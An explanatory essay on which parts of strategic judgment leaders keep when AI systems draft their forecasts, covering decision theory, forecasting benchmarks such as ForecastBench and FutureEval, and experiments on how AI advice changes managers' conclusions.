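# Which parts of strategic judgment leaders should keep when AI drafts their forecasts

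## What does strategic judgment consist of, and what does an AI draft cover?

Strategic judgment is the whole work of setting a course for a country, an army or a company under uncertainty. Leaders have rarely done it alone. Ministers rely on civil servants, commanders on their staffs, intelligence chiefs on analysts, and executives on planners and consultants. AI systems now do part of this staff work. An AI draft is a forecast, set of options or strategy text that a leader receives from an AI system before deciding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems are about as accurate on that public benchmark as superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). It is still unclear which parts of strategic judgment leaders can hand over, and whether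 they would lose something by doing so that a more accurate system would not restore.

Suppose that a health minister receives an AI-drafted outlook on epidemics. In it she finds a 20% probability that a serious respiratory epidemic will reach her country within three years, a comparison of several ways to prepare, and a recommendation to buy a reserve of medicines and protective equipment for 100 million. The 20% is a forecast in the strict sense, a probability for a stated event by a stated date. Her decision as a whole has seven parts:

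- Choosing the question: she asks whether to prepare for an epidemic, and not whether the same money would do more good in hospital wages.
- Generating options: the candidates are a national reserve, a reserve shared with neighbouring countries, and a contract for priority supply from a manufacturer.
- Estimating outcomes: someone has to put a probability on the epidemic and work out how much harm each option would prevent.
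- Weighing outcomes: she sets deaths, closed schools and lost income against 100 million of certain spending.
- Committing: she signs the purchase order, and the money is gone.
- Giving reasons: she tells parliament why she bought the reserve and what she gave up for it.
- Reviewing: two years later her ministry compares the estimates with events and decides whether to renew the stock.

The outlook on her desk contains material for the first four parts, and the same system could write her speech to parliament and, if her ministry authorized it, even place the order. The list therefore divides the work but doesn't settle who should do each part. It also shows how much a leader can accept without noticing. If she reads the outlook, agrees and signs, she has committed, but whoever instructed the AI system chose the question, and the system chose which options she saw. Power over which questions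 and options reach decision-makers is called agenda control, and advisers had it long before AI.

Professional methods for thinking ahead divide the work differently. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, summarises a five-step toolkit from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries: explore disruptions, imagine how they interact, create scenarios, devise and stress-test strategies, and recommend policies. The last step includes indicators to monitor, which prepares for a review, but the toolkit ends at the recommendation, as does the minister's AI draft.

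Governments do not always do the seven parts well without AI either. Laura Gilbert, who has worked in the British government and favours wider use of AI there, writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that she more than once watched four men from the same school produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. She traces almost every failure to questions that nobody asked. One of her cases is a £3.7 billion probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 and had forecast would bring £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The ministry paid private companies according to whether offenders reoffended, although reoffending data take two years to arrive and cannot be attributed to a single provider. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million. The forecast was bad, but on Gilbert's account the ministry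 had also failed at choosing the question, because it did not ask whether anyone could measure what it was paying for, and had left itself no early way of reviewing the reform.

### Prediction and judgment

Economists have a sharper way to cut the middle of the list. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the textbook account of a decision. A person picks an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. The payoff is u(x, θ). A prediction supplies a signal s, which changes the probabilities of the states, and the person then chooses the x that maximises the expected payoff:

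∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here F(θ | s) stands for the probabilities of the states θ after the signal s arrives. Agrawal and his co-authors drop the textbook assumption that the payoff function u is known. In their terms, prediction is information about θ, and judgment is the effort of working out u for each action in each state.

Their main illustration is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. If the bank knew whether the transaction was honest or fraudulent, the decision would be easy. When it is unsure, it needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through, and no improvement in fraud detection supplies those two figures. They make the same point about radiology. A machine might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still judge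 how valuable a biopsy would be in each case. They leave open whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the process.

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's baseline model, better prediction makes judgment more valuable as long as judgment is not too difficult. But their 2018 paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved the decision.

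The 2019 chapter assumes, in a footnote, that only humans can do judgment, so this work does not prove that values must stay with people. The justification was that no AI of the time could infer a utility function that resides in humans. Euchner and Agrawal (2025), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, still reserve the weighing of values and trade-offs for people. Yet a current language model will fill in a table of payoffs for the minister's reserve if she asks for one. The formula cannot determine whether those figures match her values or those of the people she governs.

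The formula also covers only part of her work. Estimating outcomes corresponds to prediction and weighing them to judgment, but the question and the set of actions are already set before the calculation begins. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a later paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, adds "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process, which comes closer to choosing the question and generating options. Committing, giving reasons and reviewing have no counterpart in the formula, which ends once someone has found the best x.

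### The epidemic reserve as a calculation

The minister's problem has two actions and two states, a form weather forecasters have studied since the early twentieth century. Protection costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper whenever p exceeds C/L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives this cost-loss rule and stresses that each user has their own threshold. The studies it collects put C/L at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a 10% chance of the damaging weather justifies protection for the raisin grower but not for the road authority.

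The minister's reserve costs 100 million. If it would avert a loss of 600 million in an epidemic, her threshold is 100/600, or about 16.7%.

| Loss averted, as she values it | Probability of an epidemic | Average loss without a reserve | Threshold | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 20% | 120 million | 16.7% | Buy |
| 400 million | 20% | 80 million | 25% | Do not buy |
| 600 million | 15% | 90 million | 16.7% | Do not buy |

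The top row matches the recommendation in the minister's AI draft. In the middle row, the forecast is the same, but she puts a lower value on what the reserve would save, which reverses the decision. In the bottom row, she keeps the higher value, but a slightly lower forecast also reverses the decision. Two advisers who disagree about the purchase may therefore disagree about the forecast or about the value of what the reserve would save. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, models or values. The minister can't tell which of these is in dispute if she sees only a recommendation to buy. That recommendation depends on some valuation of the loss, even if nobody wrote one down.

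Forecasters commonly grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, with lower scores better. If the true chance of an epidemic is 15%, a forecast of 20% scores only 0.0025 worse on average than a forecast of 15%, but that difference in forecasts is enough to change the decision on the purchase. The minister who buys at a true 15% pays 100 million to avoid an average loss of 90 million, a net cost of 10 million. The mistake is small because the true chance is close to the threshold for buying, while large mistakes come from forecasts or valuations that are far off.

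The rule holds only under conditions that Richardson sets out. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The user must be able to express the consequences as numbers and must be risk-neutral, caring only about the average expense over many decisions. A minister facing one epidemic may well care more about the worst case. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through an example with 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The user should accept false alarms on about 8% of the harmless days to minimize the average loss, but on about 23% to limit the rare, very large totals. By the same reasoning, a cautious minister could buy the reserve at a probability below 16.7% without miscalculating. Deciding how cautious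 to be on the public's behalf is part of weighing outcomes.

The 600 million also depends on an estimate of how many infections the reserve would prevent that the country would not have avoided anyway. That is a causal forecast, an estimate of what a choice would itself change with other causes held fixed. A conditional forecast, by contrast, is the probability of one event given that another happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) explains the difference with an election. A recession may be more likely if the opposition wins, simply because a weak economy both helps the opposition and continues after the vote. Similarly, if governments tend to buy reserves when the warning signs are already bad, epidemics will follow purchases more often than they follow inaction, and a conditional forecast would make reserves look harmful. An AI draft may present all these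 kinds of forecast with the same confidence, so the minister has to check which kind she is reading.

### What foresight teams already give to AI

Much strategic work involves no probabilities. Foresight, for example, is organised thinking about several possible futures, often through scenarios that nobody ranks by likelihood. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, gives the fullest account of AI in this work. It reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, two-thirds of whom used AI. Among the users, 69% used it to analyse or cluster trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change.

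Most were at a basic level, using AI only to gather and summarise material for options and estimates, which people then interpreted. According to one account in the survey, this made the work 10 to 15% faster. A more advanced group also used AI to propose scenarios and test ideas people had already had. A very few used it throughout the process, including to help choose and scope the research question and to communicate the results.

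Users most often named time saved as a benefit (39%). Their most common reservation was the quality and trustworthiness of the output (30%), and only 27% said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this use. The Forum and the OECD also warn of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The figures come from self-reports by members of three professional networks and predate the strongest current systems, so they are better evidence of which tasks people hand over than of how well AI now does them.

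James Ancell, writing as head of foresight at a data centre in Britain's Cabinet Office, describes a system he built to monitor world news for emerging issues and for policies that Britain might borrow in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*. Experts still had to review the system's output before it reached policymakers. He also sketches a future in which ministers put their questions to AI without going through an analyst.

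More recent evidence is patchy. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a review of 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists AI-enabled analytics among the advances in method. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge analysed 63 United Nations texts using four language-model methods. They found no technical criterion for preferring one method, so officials have to choose, and their choice affects the evidence that a government acts on. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom of information request that Britain's Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

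### Losses other than inaccuracy

The most obvious worry about an AI draft is that it may be wrong. The 20% estimate may be badly calibrated, or the system may have invented a supplier. These errors are serious, but better systems or better checking would reduce them. Other objections would apply even if the forecast were perfectly accurate.

One concerns accountability, an identifiable person's duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences. Suppose the minister buys the reserve based on a well-calibrated forecast of 20%, and parliament asks why she valued the averted loss at 600 million. If she can say only that the figure was in the draft, she hasn't explained her decision, even though the forecast was sound.

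Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make a decision that binds others. Voters or their representatives gave the minister, not the company that trained the system, authority to trade lives against taxes. Someone who accepts every number in the outlook could still object to the decision if the company's choices in effect fixed the trade-off.

Making a forecast or plan also has learning value, which is what people and organisations gain from the work apart from the product. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares an AI forecast to an essay written by a language model, because however good the result, the person who typed the prompt has missed the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He adds that a scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way. If the minister's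 officials had built the epidemic estimate themselves, they might have learned which supplier fails first in a crisis, even if their probability was worse than the AI's.

These losses can occur separately. A minister can answer fully for a decision that taught her department nothing, and an exercise with no authority behind it can still teach a department a great deal. Human authorship doesn't guarantee any of the three goods either. For example, accountability fails without any AI when policymakers, as Gilbert describes, pick interventions with effects so distant that nobody can tell whether they worked until the money is spent and everyone responsible has moved on.

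## How accurate are AI forecasts on the questions leaders face?

To judge the 20% chance of an epidemic in her outlook, the health minister needs the record, over many questions, of the system that produced it. A single outcome, whether an epidemic or three quiet years, would not show whether the forecast was too low or too high. AI systems now have such records. On short-range questions about public events, the best of them do about as well as very good human forecasters. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast the effects of a policy, events years away or rare disasters.

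### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 20% has a Brier score of (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. If a system gives each of ten events a 20% chance and two of them happen, it is perfectly calibrated and its average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

Suppose another system gives 60% to the two events that happen and 10% to the other eight. Its average is (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.04, which is far better because it separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, something calibration alone doesn't require. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

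The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, converts these scores to an index on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The two systems above would get 60 and 80, and a forecaster who always answers 50% would get 50. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. They point out that someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

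### Parity on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which the Institute generates from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which it takes from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast public events. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use search tools, extra training and several models at once.

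In July 2026 the top system was from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to set the final number. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means the observed gap between them would be unsurprising if they were. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which the Institute considers the better test of judgment because many concern novel, one-off events.

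The Institute attached caveats to the result. It last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different questions since. To compare them, it adjusts for the difficulty of each set of questions, and it acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The Institute promised to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

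### Contests against live opponents

FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids relying on an old human baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same months. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that no bot can copy them, then combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

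*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of system also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a leader who is told that "AI" matches the best humans needs to ask which system the claim refers to.

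The Metaculus Cup is a smaller contest, with about fifty questions a season, in which people and bots compete individually. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, gives the summer standings on 20 August, before the Cup closed. A bot named laertes led with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Cup's results agree with FutureEval's but are weaker evidence, because with so few questions luck strongly affects who comes first.

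### The objections of a rival, and the price in the prompt

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, disputes the parity result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although trials have shown that teams beat individuals. It adds that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. These are fair complaints about ForecastBench. The company also said that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but the two 2026 rounds no longer support that claim.

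An earlier critique, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, is closer to a minister's concerns. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and those that have resolved so far are mostly short-range. It also doesn't test whether an AI system can work out what to ask. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or left it unclear what would count as a yes. The company gives no error rate for these trials and has a commercial interest in the result. Still, neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval provides evidence against this finding, because their organisers write or select every question.

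Good Judgment's most serious charge is that AI systems copy market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price for each market question as it stood ten days before their answers are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and listed market trackers as a main source. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a cut while the market stood in the low 90s, but the margin was small. Under Brier scoring, where lower is better, a forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens, compared with 0.0064 for a forecast of 92%, but it scores 1 if the event doesn't happen.

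*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), measured how much entrants' forecasts improve on the market price they see. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than simply repeating that price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better when tested alone. In August, repeating the price would have scored about 70.9 on the market-question index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

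The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so this finding does not favour humans over AI. It matters because most questions that leaders face have no market. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price, and Dominus found that they score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. Those models lack the search tools of the best entrants, so 51.5 understates how well a good system can forecast without a price. FutureEval, which keeps its professional forecasts hidden, gives a better estimate. The ForecastBench result may not apply to a minister's question that nobody is betting on.

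Accuracy also varies by subject. According to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. That work predates the strongest current systems, but an average over many subjects can still hide poor accuracy in one of them.

### Forecasts with an "if"

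To choose a strategy, leaders need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. AI companies already sell these. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasts and expected gradual improvement. This is a second-hand account of older systems, and the Institute is preparing a better test.

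One likely source of error in conditional forecasts is that they have to be consistent with other forecasts. The probability of a recession if the opposition wins equals the probability of both events divided by the probability of an opposition win, so a system whose probabilities are inconsistent will get the conditional one wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this inconsistency by calculating how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against a model's probabilities. Suppose a system gives 25% to an epidemic within two years but only 20% to one within three. A gambler can sell it a $1 bet on the first for 25 cents and buy a $1 bet on the second for 20, and is then certain to gain at least 5 cents, because any epidemic within two years is also one within three. Using events drawn from stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar found substantial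 inconsistency. It grew as the logical links between events became richer, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead about cause, as in Alexander's example of the election and the economy. In 100 imagined elections, the economy is weak before 50 and strong before the other 50. A weak economy helps the opposition, which wins 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the other 50. Whoever wins, a recession follows half the time when the economy was already weak and a tenth of the time when it was strong. An accurate forecast would therefore put the chance of a recession at 42% if the opposition wins and 18% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on that chance.

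| Economy before the vote | Winner | Elections | Recessions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Opposition | 40 | 20 |
| Weak | Government | 10 | 5 |
| Strong | Opposition | 10 | 1 |
| Strong | Government | 40 | 4 |

The opposition wins 50 elections, and a recession follows 21 of them (42%). The government also wins 50, and a recession follows 9 (18%). Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who read them as causal would wrongly blame the opposition for the higher rate. Among elections held after the same economic conditions, the risk of recession is the same whoever wins, at 50% if the economy was weak and 10% if it was strong.

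The same comparison suggests how an AI system might make causal forecasts. It could estimate the outcome separately for every combination of background conditions and then change only the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to work through but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, according to Alexander, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The illusion also returns if a condition that matters, such as the state of the economy, is missing from the list.

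### The Freeciv test

Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. A minister who buys the reserve never sees the same three years without it. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. They stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on its state. To test a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing and play the copy forward. They then compare what the forecaster predicted for the altered game with what happened in it.

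In the first small trials, the change was either a switch of one civilization's government to a republic or a gift of 500 gold. Lee and his co-authors compared each model's forecasts with and without information about the change, and scored both against the altered game. The information slightly improved the average forecast of each of the nine models they examined. In a separate check, however, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much worse when told of a change. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 on the plain questions, 0.165 when the prompt contained an "if" that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the prompt described the switch to a republic. The model was evidently reacting to the switch rather than to the conditional wording, and its forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

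Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, and newer models may do better. The game's civilizations also follow fixed rules, whereas a real adversary may adapt to the policy. So far, the Freeciv test is more valuable for its method than for its results, which give no strong reason to trust or dismiss an AI draft's estimate of what a reserve would achieve.

### Years ahead, and rare events

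The minister's forecast covers three years. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but the superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, so its three-year questions are still open unless the event has already happened. Nobody yet has a proper score for AI systems forecasting three years ahead. In the Freeciv games, where forecasts can be checked without waiting years, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

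The Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1% and a system forecasts 0.1%. The error adds only about 0.00008 to its average score, so a system could make this mistake on every rare disaster and still rank near the top of a leaderboard. But if protection costs 1 million and the disaster would cost 500 million, protection is worth buying whenever the chance exceeds 0.2%. A leader who relies on the forecast would go without protection, saving 1 million but taking on an average loss of 5 million.

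Yes-or-no questions also ignore how large an event will be. If the question is whether cases will pass 1,000, a forecaster who expects 2,000 and one who expects 2 million can give the same answer, though they would advise the minister to buy very different quantities of masks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead asked models for a range of values, from a low estimate that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to a high estimate that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. They focused on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as the number of cases in an epidemic.

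For measles in American states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.64 to −0.41, where 1 means the two orderings agree and −1 means they are reversed. The errors were mainly in the high estimates. The stronger models detected the rapid growth and projected it forward, but the outbreaks then subsided. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but it was +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, which suggests that accelerating growth triggers the reversal. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal with Covid-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but not with influenza, which grew less explosively.

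Most of these tests gave the models unlabelled numbers, which a ministry would not do. Naming the country and start date removed the reversal for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could identify the crises when asked. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of prices in Brazil in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high. The tests on real data also limited how long models could reason before answering. That limit may not explain the errors, since the reversal in the Freeciv games was stronger among models that reasoned at length. For an epidemic reserve, these results are a better reason for caution than anything on the ForecastBench leaderboard, because the cost of the stock depends on the high estimate.

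### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have had particular difficulty predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

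One such miss does not prove that the forecasters are poorly calibrated. Events they put at 5% should happen one time in twenty, and among twenty independent forecasts of 5%, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one event happens. A forecaster who never saw a 5% event occur would be setting these probabilities too high. The miss is still evidence, because someone who had said 30% gave the event six times as much probability, and trust should shift towards that person in the same proportion.

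Repeated errors in the same direction would be more damaging, and there is some evidence of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, a dozen of these errors may reflect a single mistake, because a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace of AI will be wrong about mathematics, programming and computer use together.

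Other forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In a survey assessed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a difficult mathematics benchmark was 40% and the best result was 40.7%, but the same forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Leaders whose plans depend on what AI can do in three years therefore have reason to suspect that a superforecaster's estimate is too slow, but they have no reliable figure for how much to correct it.

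## How does an AI draft change what managers conclude?

An AI draft affects a decision only through the person who reads it. The health minister may accept the 20% chance of an epidemic, move her own estimate part of the way towards it, or ignore it, so the accuracy of her final figure depends on her as well as on the system. In most experiments, people reach better conclusions with AI advice than without it, but often worse ones than the AI alone would have reached. In one experiment with executives, the advice made their forecasts worse than their first guesses.

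### The Nvidia experiment

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a trial with about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to discuss the stock with peers in small groups. The other half consulted ChatGPT and was told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

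In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that the two halves began with similar expectations. Those who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' had improved. Çelebi gives no figure for either change in accuracy. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, and the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers treated the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

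The finding on optimism is the strongest. Participants were randomly assigned to consult ChatGPT or their peers, so the $7.31 gap between the two groups' revisions is good evidence that ChatGPT and peers pushed forecasts in different directions. The finding on accuracy is weaker because the hundreds of forecasts were all for the price of one share in one month. Suppose the average first forecast was $140, and the ChatGPT group moved to $145 while the peer group moved to $138. The peer group would be more accurate if the price ended at $130, but the ChatGPT group would be if it ended at $150. Decimals are a weak measure of confidence, because someone who copies a chatbot's figure copies its decimals too.

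No group revised its forecasts without advice, so it is unclear how much people would have changed their forecasts just by thinking again. The ChatGPT users also couldn't talk to colleagues, and the trial can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the chatbot. The trial used an older version of ChatGPT without current market data, and no one seems to have published a repeat with a newer model.

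The optimism may have come from the model. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which the finance professor T. Clifton Green presented evidence that language models are too optimistic about shares and extrapolate strongly from past returns. Changing the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly. Nvidia's price had risen steeply before the experiment, so a model that extrapolates this way would have forecast further rises.

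### A biased assistant that still helped

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), had a much more favourable result. In November 2023, 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. A control group had a much weaker model instructed to give no forecasts.

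Average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased assistant, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were far worse. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant. Much of this odd result comes from a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some participants may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The biased assistant still helped, then, although Schoenegger and his co-authors excluded the question only after seeing the results.

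Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through numbers with a capable model was useful in itself. The AI may also have helped because few people know how many commercial flights take off on 31 December, so even a rough figure of the right size is useful. The executives in the Nvidia trial could see the recent share price, which is already a reasonable forecast for the next month, so advice could add less. Schoenegger's experiment had no group working without AI, so its percentages measure the advantage over using a weak chatbot.

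### Who is better alone

Whether a person improves on an AI draft depends a great deal on which of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances measured in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. They outperformed people by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but underperformed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

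For example, in one of these experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

Most of those systems were not language models. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' October 2026 update, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers that AI agents found and read. The results are similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it, if scores follow a bell curve. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, or 0.20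 lower without the outliers. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody has caught.

The kind of work also matters. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI showed losses when people chose from a fixed set of answers (−0.27) and gains when they created something (+0.19, though this gain could be chance). An older experiment by the consultancy BCG had similar results. Participants using GPT-4 did 40% better at devising new products but 23% worse at solving a business problem. On the product task, they did best when they left GPT-4's output alone. This gives leaders some reason to expect more from working with AI on options than from adjusting its probabilities.

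Predicting which ventures will succeed is closer to what executives do. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The campaigns were still running, and the models and people received the same anonymous summaries. The ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the final result. The best investor's ranking scored 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

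This was a mechanical merger, in which nobody reconsidered their judgment after reading the model's analysis. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The managers looked better by another measure, as their five favourites raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. An executive with money to invest would care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures correctly.

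Whether the AI or the human performs better can also depend on circumstances. heise online's *AI as boss* reports a business simulation in which GPT-4o, another older model, outperformed human players on many measures but handled unexpected events badly. A leader who has learned to defer to a system in calm periods may therefore keep deferring when unexpected events make its output less reliable.

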